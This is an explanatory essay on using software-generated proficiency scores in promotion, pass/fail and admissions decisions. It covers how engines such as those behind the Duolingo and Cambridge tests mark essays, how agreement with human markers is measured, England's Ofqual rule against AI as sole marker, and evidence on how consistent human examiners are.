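# Automated proficiency estimates in promotion, pass/fail and admissions decisions: the case for restricting them and the case against

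## How software assigns a level, and the ways a level can be used

Automated proficiency estimation uses software to place a student at a level of knowledge or skill. The software takes in an essay, a speech recording or past results and returns a proficiency label, which is a level or category such as "B2", a grade band or "meets standard". A label or mark is a model-based estimate when a statistical or AI model, rather than a person, produces it. The practice is older than the current wave of AI. Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper published in January 2026 by England's exams regulator, Ofqual, describes automated essay marking as well established in two large admissions tests, the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) and the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL).

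People disagree about whether automated proficiency estimates should decide promotion to the next school year, pass or fail, and admission. These decisions are high-stakes because they have serious effects on a student and are hard to reverse. Some people would keep model-based estimates out of them. Others would let an estimate decide once enough evidence supports it. A third group would have software do much of the marking and bring in people for students near the pass mark. Much depends on whether the estimate is an advisory label, which decision-makers weigh and can set aside, or a decisive criterion, which determines the outcome by rule or in practice.

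### From an essay to a decision

The language-learning company Duolingo sells an English test that students take at home. Its *Official Guide for Test Takers* (2026) describes how an essay contributes to the overall score. Near the end of the test, the student has three to five minutes to write at length on a prompt. A grading engine analyses the text for content, coherence, vocabulary and grammar, and the result counts toward a writing subscore. Duolingo then averages the subscores for speaking, writing, reading and listening and rounds to the nearest 5 to get an overall score between 10 and 160.

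Suppose a student gets 120 for reading and 115 for each of the other three subscores. The average is 116.25, so the overall score is 115. Before that score can be used in a decision, someone has to set a cut score, the lowest score that earns a given label, such as a pass. Universities set their own, and Times Higher Education lists a Duolingo cutoff of 120 for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The student is 5 points short. If the writing subscore had been 125, the average would have been 118.75 and the overall score 120, which would have met the requirement.

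Duolingo sets a second group of score boundaries when it matches scores to the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which the Council of Europe developed. *UniversalCEFR* (Imperial, Barayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework as a language-independent guide to ability in reading, writing, listening and speaking. Its six levels, A1, A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2, range from beginner to mastery. The Council of Europe's *A tip for your tongue* mentions local versions in countries including Mexico and Malaysia.

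People also choose where one level ends and the next begins. Duolingo's *Score interpretation* (2019), a table for its English test, put B1 at scores from 60 to 85. Duolingo's later table for its learning app's progress score, which also runs to 160, extends B1 to 99. A score of 90 is therefore above B1 in the first table but within it in the second. The tables serve different products, and there may be good reasons for the difference.

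Some cut scores are themselves estimates. A university that has always required 90 on TOEFL needs an equivalent score on each other test it accepts. According to Duolingo English Test staff, admissions teams get this from a concordance study, which estimates how scores on two tests of similar skills correspond.

### What the software does with the text

Automated marking (American sources call it automated scoring) is any marking of a student's response by software. The simplest kind applies a fixed rule. If the answer is "oxygen", examiners decide in advance whether to accept the chemical symbol and which misspellings to allow, and the software gives the mark to every response that fits. Essays need more than a fixed rule, and there are three main approaches to marking them.

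In the oldest method, designers choose measurable features of a text, collect essays that people have already marked, and fit a formula that predicts the human mark from the features. Cambridge's free practice tool Write & Improve works roughly like this. According to Write & Improve, its training data is 30 million words of learners' exam essays, with examiners' scores from 0 to 13 tied to the CEFR. The algorithm picks out the features that separate, for example, a 7 from an 8, and a new essay gets the score of the essays whose features it shares. In *Keeping Artificial Intelligence Human*, Xu, a research manager at Cambridge, gives the example of automated markers there that compare pairs of neighbouring words in a response with the pairs that learners at each level tend to use. Xu concedes that this works poorly for humour, wordplay and metaphor, where good writers are least like one another.

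The features are indirect measures of skill, and they work only for the kind of writer represented in the training data. In the Write & Improve help page *I am a native speaker. Why are my scores so low?*, Diane explains that fluent native speakers get low scores because the training essays contain nothing like their prose, and Churchill's speeches would score badly too.

An advantage of a feature-based engine is that an expert can inspect it. If the formula is a simple regression, every feature has a visible weight, and designers can leave out features that lie outside the construct, the knowledge or skill that the test-maker wants to measure. Designers are often tempted to include length, which Williamson notes may bring the automated marks closer to human ones even though it means nothing in itself. Sentence length does track level, though. Of the 100 features that Imperial and colleagues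 measured across 13 languages, length-based ones such as characters per sentence had the strongest association with CEFR level. Commercial vendors are unwilling to disclose the details of their models, so the expert who inspects the engine may have to be one of the vendor's own. A feature-based engine also gives the same essay the same mark every time.

A neural network trained on human-marked essays also predicts the human mark, but nobody gives it a list of features. During training it forms its own numerical representations of the text and combines them through many layers, in a way that even specialists cannot follow. It still returns the same mark for the same essay. According to Williamson, without further investigation nobody could tell, for example, whether the mark depended only on the first half of a student's answer. Researchers can estimate which words affected a mark, but many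 of their methods use a second model to explain the first, and that explanation can be wrong.

The newest approach uses a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text. A test-maker can fine-tune one, which means continuing its training on marked essays, or can simply give it the mark scheme and the essay and prompt it for a mark. With the second option, one general system could mark many different tasks, and the test-maker would not need to gather marked essays first. This is an advantage for school exams, because exam boards rarely reuse questions or try them out in advance. However, the test-maker has less control, because it cannot list or choose the text the model was first trained on, and a second run on the same essay may produce a different mark. A prompted LLM will also generate reasons for its mark, but Williamson cites Naismith and colleagues (2023),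 who worked with GPT-4 and warned that the reasons may not reflect how the model reached the rating.

The table condenses Williamson's comparison.

| Kind of engine | Can experts trace how the mark arose? | Same essay, same mark every time? | Does it learn from human-marked work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula built on chosen text features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network trained on marked work | No | Yes | Yes |
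| LLM fine-tuned on marked work | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| LLM given a mark scheme | No | Not necessarily | No |

A mark can be repeatable and still wrong, because an engine that undervalues a certain way of writing will do so in every essay where it appears. Whether the marks are any good has to be tested for all four rows, and the results go out of date fast. Imperial and colleagues had models assign CEFR levels to texts, some written by learners and some written as reading material, and scored the results by F1, a measure of correct classification that here runs from 0 to 100. ModernBERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned on labelled texts, averaged 61.3 across the 13 languages. The best of the prompted models, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, averaged 43.2 with descriptions of the levels in its prompt. Always guessing the most common level scored 19.3. But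 the prompted models were small open ones from 2024 and early 2025, far weaker than what a test-maker could use at the end of 2026, and it would be a mistake to assume that the ranking still holds with stronger models. Morley and Walland (2025), in *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking*, see potential for LLMs to mark more accurately than earlier methods, but they criticise researchers for concentrating on accuracy and paying less attention to explanation and bias.

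### Measuring agreement with human marks

Test-makers usually evaluate an engine by comparing its marks with human marks on the same responses. Exact agreement is the share of responses on which the two marks are identical. Adjacent agreement is the share on which they differ by one point. Both figures are easy to understand, but they can make an engine look more accurate than it is. If nine students in ten are at B1, software that labels everybody B1 without assessing their responses reaches 90% exact agreement.

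Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for agreement by chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Number the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let O(i, j) be the number of responses that the human marker put at level i and the software at level j. Let E(i, j) be the number that chance would put there: the human marker's total for level i, times the software's total for level j, divided by the number of responses. Then

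QWK = 1 − [ Σ (i − j)² × O(i, j) ] ÷ [ Σ (i − j)² × E(i, j) ]

where both sums run over every pair of levels. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Because of the square, one miss by two levels costs as much as four misses by one level.

An invented example shows what the figure leaves out. Twenty students each write an essay. Human markers put six at B1, eight at B2 and six at C1. The pass mark is B2. Three engines then mark the same essays.

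| | Engine A | Engine B | Engine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human B1, software B1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Human B1, software B2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Human B2, software B1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Human B2, software B2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Human B2, software C1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Human C1, software B1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Human C1, software B2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Human C1, software C1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Exact agreement | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Adjacent agreement | 20% | 20% | 0% |
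| QWK | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human pass, software fail | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Human fail, software pass | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For Engine A, four students are one level off, so the upper sum is 4. By chance, we would expect 2.4 students in each of the four combinations that are one level apart and 1.8 in each of the two that are two levels apart. The lower sum is 4 × 2.4 + 2 × 1.8 × 4 = 24, and QWK is 1 − 4/24, or 0.83. Engine B gives the same sums. Engine C makes only one error, but it is off by two levels and so also counts as 4. Its lower sum is also 24.

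Engine B changes nobody's result, because all its errors are between B2 and C1. Engine A fails two students whom human raters had passed and passes two whom they had failed. Engine C has by far the highest exact agreement, but it fails one of the six strongest writers in the group. A university that saw only the QWK could not tell the three engines apart, so it would have to ask about errors near the cut score.

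Published guidance gives other reasons for caution about these figures. Williamson finds that testing experts agree that a match with human marks is not enough to justify an automated score. In their best-practice guidelines, McCaffrey and colleagues (2022) at ETS, the American organisation behind TOEFL and the GRE, set no general threshold for acceptable agreement. They also point out that disagreement between software and a person differs in kind from disagreement between two people. Two human markers disagree because each has quirks, but software may also depart from human marks systematically, which can raise or lower the scores of a whole group of students together.

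### Five degrees of use

The lowest-stakes use is practice feedback. The student sees an estimate and may revise the essay and resubmit it, but the estimate has no other consequence. Criterion, an online writing service, uses ETS's *e-rater Scoring Engine* this way to return a score and comments on possible errors.

A test-maker can also use software to check a human mark. A person and the software mark the essay separately, and if their marks differ widely, the essay goes to a second person or the marker gets more training. The student never receives the automated mark. The human marker does not see it either, so it cannot influence the human mark, a risk Williamson raises for arrangements in which people review marks the software has already given.

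In a stronger role, the estimate is one of two marks that both count. The test-maker averages them, adds them or combines them with a weighted formula, and can again send responses to another marker when the two marks differ widely.

Software may instead give the first mark, with people marking only a random sample of responses or those that the system flags as unusual or uncertain. This approach, called hybrid marking, saves labour but creates problems that the milder uses avoid. Some students get a human mark and others an automated one, in practice on slightly different criteria. Williamson also asks what should happen when a check finds a bad mark that nobody can explain, and whether people must then re-mark everything. Human review of every response would avoid the question, but it would save no work, and tired reviewers might accept the software's marks without checking them properly.

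At the far end, software is the sole marker of a response. Ofqual's rules exclude this for the qualifications it regulates. The line between sole and hybrid marking is blurred, though. If people mark a tenth of the essays in a hybrid exam, software is still the sole marker of the rest. Williamson also leaves open whether it counts as human review if the only people involved are statisticians monitoring averages and distributions.

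### The stakes of the test and the weight of the estimate

Bennett and Zhang (2015), whom Williamson follows here, treat the stakes of a test and the software's share in the result as separate reasons for demanding evidence. When software only checks human marking in a school-leaving exam, the stakes are high but the software contributes little to the result. In a practice app, the software's estimate is the only mark, but hardly anything depends on it. The demand for evidence is greatest when both the stakes and the software's share are high.

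The weight of an automated estimate depends partly on its share of the total score. Suppose an essay makes up a fifth of a test scored out of 100, and the essay mark is the average of one human and one automated mark. The software then supplies a tenth of the total. If its mark is 10 percentage points too low, the student loses one point overall, which changes the outcome only for someone within a point of the cut score. The weight also depends on the admission rule. If the university requires a minimum mark in writing and takes that mark from the software alone, a low automated mark can be enough to reject an applicant, even though the essay is still a fifth of the test.

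### Practice estimates and certified scores

Cambridge uses automated marking at both ends of this range. Write & Improve gives a learner a level in under 15 seconds, according to Xu, and allows unlimited new attempts. Diane's *How does Write & Improve work?* calls it "a pedagogical tool and a practice environment" whose "estimated CEFR level" lets learners follow their progress. Diane's *I am a C1/C2 speaker but the essay I wrote* gives a warning that matters for placement: the tool grades the piece of writing, not the writer's overall proficiency, so a proficient speaker who does a beginners' task can come out at A2. Cambridge One's *How do I know my estimated CEFR level* describes the levels from Cambridge's digital practice tests as only an indication.

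For certified exams, Cambridge combines automated marking with human examiners. Cambridge English's *A guide to hybrid marking of Writing* (2025) covers digital exams that include B1 Preliminary and B2 First. Each exam has its own automated marker, which Cambridge trained on tens of thousands of responses to that exam. Human examiners mark responses on which the software's confidence is low, responses that look unusual and might involve cheating, and a random sample. A candidate's final score may therefore come from either an examiner or the software. Cambridge English says that the automated score is as reliable as a certified examiner's, but the guide gives no figures to support this.

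Duolingo also separates practice from certification, but it gives people a different role. Its free practice test is shorter and unsupervised, and it returns only an estimated range, which Duolingo describes as less accurate than the real test. The certified score is for admissions, placement, and progress or exit requirements. Human proctors review every certified test for rule-breaking, while the grading engine produces the score. Universities also receive the student's writing sample and a video of the speaking sample, so an admissions officer who doubts the score can check them but isn't required to.

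The progress score in Duolingo's learning app is a third product on a 160-point scale. It rises as a learner completes lessons, and Duolingo presents it as a measure of how much of the course the learner has covered and what they can do with the language. Duolingo (2025) announced in September 2025 that users could show the score on their LinkedIn profiles, where employers look. heise's *LinkedIn*, a German news report on the launch, quotes the company describing the score as "transparent proof of acquired language skills". The most advanced courses run to 120, which is also MIT's cutoff on the certified test, but a learner can reach 120 in the app by finishing lessons, without a proctor or an exam.

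## The case for keeping automated estimates out of high-stakes decisions

People who want a ban usually have no quarrel with practice tools. If one of those puts a B2 essay at B1, the learner can shrug and try again. They object to letting the same kind of estimate settle whether a student passes, moves up a year or gets a university place. At its strongest, their argument has four premises:

1. Someone who can understand a student's work should make any judgement of it that could change the student's life.
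2. Current AI systems do not understand the work as a reader does, and nobody can show that they weighed all of it.
3. A single system that marks a whole cohort repeats its errors across that cohort.
4. The student bears the cost of a wrong result.

The conclusion is that a model-based estimate should never be the decisive criterion for promotion, pass/fail or admission. The argument does not depend on software being less accurate than people on average. A supporter of the ban could accept all four premises and still concede that an engine agrees with senior examiners more often than junior examiners do, so agreement figures alone are unlikely to refute the argument.

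### What understanding adds to marking

Examiners can mark some answers without understanding much. In studies that Williamson draws on, Suto and Greatorex (2006, 2008) found that markers of high-stakes exams use several strategies. For a short answer, they may only check whether the words on the answer line match the mark scheme. For an essay, they have to evaluate its meaning, structure and logic, and they have to read a long or unexpected response even more closely. So the first premise is weak for a one-number answer and much stronger for an essay. For a multiple-choice question, experts use their judgement when they write the question and the answer key, and any software that can read the student's choice can then mark it.

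But even an examiner who relies on shortcuts can understand the sentences on the page, and Williamson treats this understanding as a fallback for all human marking. An examiner can notice that an answer is strange and slow down. Lottridge and colleagues (2023) found that engines built on BERT, an early language model from Google, were more likely than an older feature-based engine to give undeserved marks to shuffled words and to nonsense written in complex language. That result is now out of date because models have become far stronger, and an exam board would have to repeat the test on whichever model it meant to use.

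Bennett and Zhang (2015) recommended including trained human markers unless a broad base of evidence justified relying on software alone. Their main reason was that people can understand what they read: "Computers, at least as yet, cannot." As "as yet" implies, this could change as technology improves. Williamson thinks LLMs still cannot understand what they read, while acknowledging that philosophers have long debated what understanding is and that current systems do excellently on reasoning and mathematics tasks. If understanding matters only because it helps a marker deal with unusual answers, a test-maker can check how the software marks such answers without settling that debate.

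Some people hold the premise for a different reason, which no such test would address. They think a student who writes for an important exam is owed a human reader. Bennett and Zhang asked how people's writing would change if they knew their audience could not really understand or react to it. Williamson extends the question to exams, where students might lose both a human audience and the knowledge that a human authority oversees their mark. The effect on students is unknown, and Williamson suggests monitoring it over time.

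### Work that the software may have ignored

The premise that nobody can show what the software weighed holds for neural networks and LLMs, whose marks experts cannot trace, but not for a simple formula with visible weights. Opponents of automated marking can still object to what such a formula measures. Dorsey and colleagues (2024), whom Williamson quotes, say that automated engines typically evaluate only a small fraction of what a test's definition of writing includes, and that software can correlate highly with human markers while attending to different features. An expert who inspects an older engine may therefore find that it left out much of what matters, but cannot check a newer engine this way.

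Experiments can partly show what affects an engine's marks. A test-maker could take a few thousand essays, damage the final paragraphs and see whether the marks fall. If they did, that would be good evidence that endings generally affect the engine's marks, but it would not establish that the ending affected a particular student's mark. A student who has just failed probably cares more about their own mark than about the average. Methods for explaining individual marks exist, but Lottridge and colleagues (2024) judged that none yet gave excellent results for deep neural networks. This premise depends heavily on present technology, and a better method of explanation could remove most of its force.

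### Errors that do not cancel out

Repeated errors are a separate problem from frequent ones, as an invented example shows. Nine examiners each mark one question of a nine-question exam. Each examiner's error has a standard deviation (a typical size) of 1 mark and may go in either direction. If the nine errors are unrelated, some of them cancel. Software then marks the same exam with the same typical error on each answer, but its errors are related, so fewer cancel. A student whose style it undervalues in question 1 is likely to lose marks in question 2 as well.

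For n answers, each with an error of standard deviation s, and a correlation of r between the errors on any two answers, the standard deviation of the error in the total is

s × √( n × [1 + (n − 1) × r] )

With nine answers and s = 1, the typical error in the total is 3 marks if the errors are unrelated (r = 0), 5.2 marks if their correlation is 0.25, and 9 marks if they are identical (r = 1). Anyone who checked the marks question by question would see no difference in accuracy between the examiners and the software. In practice, examiners who train together also share some errors, so their typical error in the total would be above 3 marks.

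If software gives every student 2 marks too few and the exam board sets the pass mark after marking, the board can correct the error by lowering the pass mark by 2. An error that affects only students who write in a certain way is worse, because no single pass mark can correct it. Williamson also warns that a bias in a general-purpose model may carry over into every application built on it. Two exam boards using the same model could then make the same mistakes about the same students, whereas a harsh examiner affects only the scripts they mark.

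An automated system can repeat the same error across many students, but once someone identifies the error, the test-maker can correct it everywhere at once. That is harder with hundreds of examiners who each have different habits. The repetition is most dangerous while nobody has noticed the error, or when people can see that a mark is wrong but cannot tell which other students the same fault affected.

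The premise about the harm a wrong decision does is the least controversial of the four. By itself it doesn't favour people over software, because a student loses the same place when an examiner wrongly fails them. Supporters of a ban use it to argue that an organisation should produce strong evidence before it adopts automated marking, since the organisation gets the savings while the student takes the risk of a bad result.

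### What would survive a perfect marker

Most of the case for restricting automated estimates depends on the possibility that they are wrong. If software always gave the mark that a panel of the best examiners would agree on, it would have no errors to repeat, and no student would be harmed by one. Students might still want to know how it reached a mark, but being able to trace the process would no longer matter much for accuracy. The belief that a student is owed a human reader would remain, because it doesn't depend on accuracy.

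Williamson also describes two effects on the exam system that accurate software would not prevent, the first of which concerns standards. Baird and Black (2013) regard marking in curriculum-based exams as based on values, which examiners draw from their discipline, their knowledge of how students learn it and the wider culture. Because these values change, software that perfectly reproduced the judgement of examiners in 2026 would still be applying that judgement to students in 2031. An exam board could retrain the software on newer human marks, but people would have to keep producing those marks.

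The other effect is on teachers. Many examiners in England are practising teachers who mark for a season and use what they learn in the classroom. If exam boards stopped hiring them, schools could lose that expertise, and fewer people would be able to tell when the software had gone wrong. Boards could train teachers in another way, though Williamson doubts that the training would survive once boards no longer needed teachers to mark.

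Another argument for restriction is based on what students expect. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), a blog post by Williamson and Jo Handford, describes qualifications as a social contract. Students put in years of work expecting trained people to mark their exams. This is a good reason not to change the marking halfway through a course. It is a weaker reason for a permanent ban, because such expectations come from promises and established practice, and an exam board could tell future students in advance that software would mark their work. The public might still not accept the change. Williamson points to the strong reactions when England altered its assessment arrangements during the COVID-19 pandemic.

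### England's rule

England has put a version of this position into regulation. In September 2023 Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations, the bodies that set exams and issue qualifications, to confirm that its rules did not permit AI as the sole marker of students' work. Gateway Qualifications, one of these bodies, explained the reasoning in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* (2023). Ofqual's rules define an assessor as "a person" who marks work, or reviews the marking, by making judgements against a set of criteria, so software cannot be the assessor. Gateway Qualifications applied the rule to all its qualifications, including those that schools and colleges mark themselves.

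The argument from definition would rule out even a perfect automated marker, until Ofqual rewrote the definition. In an April 2024 policy paper, Ofqual gave further reasons for caution. Bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how marks are produced could all make results unfair (Ofqual, 2024). It called its approach precautionary, which here means guarding against a serious harm before there is proof that it will occur. Ofqual justified this partly by the scale of the system, in which some 240 awarding organisations issue about 11 million certificates a year that employers and universities rely on. But it also wrote that it would need more evidence to be assured that AI was appropriate as a sole marker, and that it might amend its rules.

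The rule applies only to AI, which doesn't include all marking software. Ofqual adopted the British government's description of AI as adaptive, able to go beyond its original purpose, and autonomous, able to make decisions without a person. This excludes computer-based marking that has no potential to adapt and follows criteria clearly set by human experts. Marking with an answer key is clearly excluded, while a feature-based essay engine is harder to classify. Its formula stays fixed once designers have fitted it, but the weights come from data, and no expert chose them individually.

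The rule's scope is also unclear. Williamson mostly says that AI may not be the sole mechanism for determining a mark, but writes in one passage that using it as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply. The difference matters a lot for an exam in which software marks most of the responses and people mark the rest. The rule also binds only awarding organisations, so it does not govern which English tests a university may accept or how a school decides who moves up a year.

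### Evidence for each exam

Williamson's January 2026 working paper treats the worry about ignored work as a regulatory problem. Ofqual's Condition H5.2 requires a result to take account of all the admissible evidence, meaning the work that the rules allow to count. An exam board can guarantee that it feeds a student's whole answer into the software, but if nobody can inspect the engine, the board would struggle to show that the mark depended on the whole answer. Williamson says a board would need further investigations to build up that evidence, but does not say this is impossible.

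Those investigations are expensive for English school exams because boards rarely reuse questions, so they cannot rely on last year's results. Schneider and colleagues (2023), who studied automated marking of short answers, recommend testing the software on every new exam, even if it did well on a large set of earlier questions, which requires people to mark a sample of the new answers. The researchers acknowledge that this is a "major hurdle" that takes away much of the benefit. Williamson expects AI marking to remain more practical for now in areas such as English language testing, where a test-maker can use the same kind of task with similar candidates for years and spread the cost.

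Ofqual's blog post was blunter than the working paper, saying that AI was "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. That may have been right, but the working paper alone cannot establish it, since Williamson states that it does not review how well different models mark. The paper discusses principles, using examples from other people's studies, and is less hostile to automated marking than the blog post. Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for using AI marks in high-stakes exams under the right conditions. The frameworks that the paper recommends for evaluating such marks do not require software to understand a text as people do, so they offer little support for the view that only a being with understanding should ever decide a result.

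Ofqual does favour using AI to train markers and check their work. This fits the four premises well, because a person has still read every answer. A systematic fault in the software would mostly waste reviewers' time. It could still be unfair if it drew more attention to some students' scripts than to others', and Williamson wants exam boards to monitor for that. The exam board AQA planned a trial of this use in summer 2024, according to Tes' *Exams* (2024), a news report on the policy. AQA intended to use GCSE and A-level data to see how closely AI marks matched senior markers'.

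### The update of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Ofqual replaced its policy paper with a new version. The clearest change is in emphasis. The original summary (Ofqual, 2024) began with the arrival of widely accessible generative AI in 2023 and mentioned new risks to coursework. The new summary refers to the rapid development of AI and adds efficiency, productivity, innovation and growth to the possible benefits. The list of ministers who asked for the paper now includes the Secretary of State for Business and Trade. The new summary also replaces a reference to the government's 2023 plan for AI regulation with three aims: to enable safe innovation and growth, to keep regulation proportionate, transparent and effective, and to continue managing risks.

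Ofqual kept its five objectives of fairness for students, validity, security, public confidence and innovation. Its "regulatory approach remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice for teachers of deaf children. The new paper covers how awarding organisations use AI and how students' own use of it affects assessment.

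Companies that sell assessment technology welcomed the change of tone but did not treat it as permission. RM says in *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* that it is adding AI marking to its platform alongside human involvement. It also reports that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

### Australia and Texas

Australia's education ministers decided in 2018 against machine marking of the writing test in NAPLAN, the country's national assessment of literacy and numeracy. Texas legislators have introduced three bills to ban AI marking of written answers (HB 5282, HB 167 and HB 148). Changing such a ban would require another law, whereas Ofqual can amend its own conditions as evidence comes in.

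### Warnings from people who tested the software

Supporters of a ban can also quote researchers who work on automated marking. Williamson collects several judgments from 2024, all about models that are now old. Tate and colleagues advised against using AI for high-stakes final assessment or to replace teachers' evaluation. They had tried to make the marks more consistent by lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is. For some models and groups of students, the marks became more variable, and the researchers could not explain why.

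Henkel and colleagues found that GPT-4, with no fine-tuning and little work on the prompt, marked short answers as well as expert human raters did, but they still recommended such models only for low-stakes assessment. Kortemeyer similarly thought AI could give useful feedback on open-ended answers but might not be ready for high-stakes exams. These cases suggest that researchers wanted more than accuracy before recommending AI for high-stakes use.

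Johnson and Zhang used GPT-4o to score essays from a prompt with no marked examples, and to predict each writer's race or ethnicity. The model was better at predicting race or ethnicity than at predicting the score. Scores also differed between the predicted groups, and Johnson and Zhang could not determine which aspects of the essays caused the differences. They advised thinking twice before scoring essays this way without careful evaluation.

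The most detailed warning came from inside the testing industry. Casabianca and colleagues at ETS worked through a full validity argument for GPT-4 scores on a high-stakes writing test, setting out the reasoning and evidence that the scores support their intended use. They judged the evidence too weak for ETS to report those scores unless it combined them with human ratings, scores from its older e-rater engine or both. ETS has a commercial interest in e-rater, so its researchers' willingness to rely on that engine deserves some caution. Their two main requests are reasonable regardless of that interest. They asked for better evidence that GPT-4 would give the same score again and for a comparison with human marks on a larger sample.

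These findings are close to worthless as evidence of what software can do at the end of 2026. An exam board that cited GPT-4o's errors to reject a current model would be making a poor argument. The requests for evidence are still more relevant than the findings. A new model may well pass all the tests that the old ones failed, but someone has to run those tests on the exam and students it will be used for. Casabianca and colleagues warned that this work was slow and costly enough to make a ready-made LLM less economical than it looked.

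### Does a ban shield human markers?

Critics say that a ban holds software to a standard nobody applies to people. The e-Assessment Association, a professional body whose members include technology providers, made this case in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*. It argues that exam boards already use double marking and statistical checks because examiners get tired and drift from the marking standard. It would therefore judge AI by whether it can make the existing process more accurate and fair, rather than by whether it is perfect. The association cites a project with more than 91% agreement with benchmark marks, in which people reviewed the responses for which the software's confidence was low. It doesn't name the system or describe the tasks, so the figure is hard to interpret.

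Zerilli and colleagues (2019) had already made a similar objection about transparency in general. They accept that neural networks are opaque but argue that people are not much less so, since we can't observe one another's thinking either. Williamson agrees that examiners cannot fully explain how they arrive at a mark. The objection is strong against Condition H5.2, because exam boards do not usually have to prove that a tired examiner took in the last page of an essay.

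Maclure (2021) replies that this compares the wrong things. A judge may be biased, but works within an institution designed to limit the effects of bias. Examiners likewise have training, a common mark scheme and supervisors who monitor their marking, and students can ask for a review. Adams (2023) adds that we can often make sense of a person's decision from the outside because we know the social norms that guide it, but we have no comparable knowledge about an AI system.

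The reply works well for a large exam board, but less well for a teacher who decides alone whether a pupil repeats the year, with no second reader or agreed criteria. It also does not rule out building similar checks around software, as the e-Assessment Association proposes. Maclure concludes only that human weaknesses do not justify leniency towards AI. An argument for a ban also needs the other premises, especially the claim that current software cannot meet a demanding standard of evidence.

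Supporters of a ban can still acknowledge the flaws in human marking. They can keep the decision with people and use software to find examiners who are too harsh, too generous or inconsistent. This is Ofqual's preferred use of AI, and an exam board that adopted it would probably learn more about its human markers' errors than it knows now.

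## The case for letting validated automated scores decide

If software can spot an examiner who marks too harshly, it could perhaps give the mark itself. Supporters of that step point to how exams are marked now. Exam boards in England have about three months to mark some 15 million scripts, according to Ofqual's *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don’t …yet* (2019). They cannot have two people mark everything, and Williamson notes that a second marker is unlikely to check any given answer. In most cases, a student's mark is the opinion of one person, who may be tired or may have drifted from the standard since marking began.

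Fatigue doesn't affect automated marking, and many engines give the same essay the same mark every time. Results can also come quickly. Pearson, which runs the Pearson Test of English (PTE), promises them within two days in almost all cases. Williamson adds that cheaper marking might bring qualifications to more schools. Supporters conclude that automated scores should decide the outcome if good evidence shows they are at least as sound as the human marks they would replace.

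Some who make the first half of this argument don't accept the second. The e-Assessment Association still calls human oversight fundamental, and the project it praises for 91% agreement kept an audit trail so that people could scrutinise every decision. The organisations that have let software decide most of a score are the companies that sell English tests.

### How consistent human marking is

*Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, published by Ofqual in 2018) provides the largest body of evidence on English school exams. During live marking, exam boards add "seeds" to each examiner's queue, which are answers that senior examiners have already marked. Seeds typically make up about 5% of the queue, and the examiner doesn't know which answers they are. The difference between the examiner's mark and the senior examiners' "definitive" mark measures consistency. The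 report draws on 16.4 million such comparisons from summer 2017, nearly all of them from seeds.

To get from single answers to grades, they took the average difference and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) for each question. They then added these up over all the questions in a qualification:

average error in the total = μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₙ

standard deviation of the error in the total = √( σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ² )

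The second line assumes that errors on different questions are unrelated. That is reasonable when different examiners mark different questions but, as explained earlier, not when a single engine marks them all. Finally, the researchers treated the total error as normally distributed, calculated how likely a student with each possible mark was to have received the definitive grade, and averaged these probabilities over the marks that students actually got.

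Suppose, for example, that a grade is 10 marks wide and the typical error in a student's total is 5 marks. A student in the middle of the grade has a 68% chance of getting the definitive grade, and a student on the boundary has a 48% chance. If marks are spread evenly across the grade, the average chance is about 61%. With a typical error of 2 marks, the average rises to 84%, but a student on the boundary still has only an even chance.

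In the real data, the probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Sherwood (2019), in *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. That’s the good news…*, read each subject's average off Ofqual's chart.

| Subject | Approximate share of grades that match the definitive grade |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 96% |
| Biology | 85% |
| Economics | 74% |
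| Religious studies | 66% |
| English language | 61% |
| History | 56% |

Sherwood averaged all 14 subjects in the chart, weighted by number of candidates, got 75%, and concluded that one grade in four is wrong. Ofqual objects to the word "wrong", giving the example of an essay on the border between "clear knowledge" and "detailed knowledge", where some examiners would award 7 marks and others 8, and neither mark is a mistake. Rhead and colleagues likewise call the comparison with a single definitive mark stringent, and say the probabilities would be higher if they could count other legitimate marks. In every qualification, the probability of receiving either the definitive grade or an adjacent one was above 0.95.

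Ofqual is probably right about the word, but the correction does not help the student much. Someone who misses a university place because their essay happened to go to the examiner who gave it 7 marks has lost the place by luck, even if both marks were legitimate. This is the supporters' best point, and it is strongest for essay subjects, since human examiners in mathematics already mark with little inconsistency.

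The figures overstate examiners' consistency if exam boards choose seeds that are easy to mark, and understate it if the seeds are awkward. An examiner may also remember a seed from earlier. Still, the general picture seems stable, as Rhead and colleagues found no real change between 2013 and 2017. England's rates of exact agreement on six-mark questions were also broadly within the 46% to 75% range they found in international studies. Ofqual cited this kind of comparison in 2025 when it defended marking as generally good. A supporter of automation could cite it too, since it suggests that examiners elsewhere disagree about as much.

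When schools asked exam boards to review marking in summer 2025, the boards found errors in 38.8% of the exam components they reviewed, according to Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?*. This figure is more dramatic but deserves less weight, because schools mostly ask for a review when a mark looks suspicious. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* reports that schools requested reviews for only 2.7% of GCSE component entries, so the error rate among the rest could be far lower.

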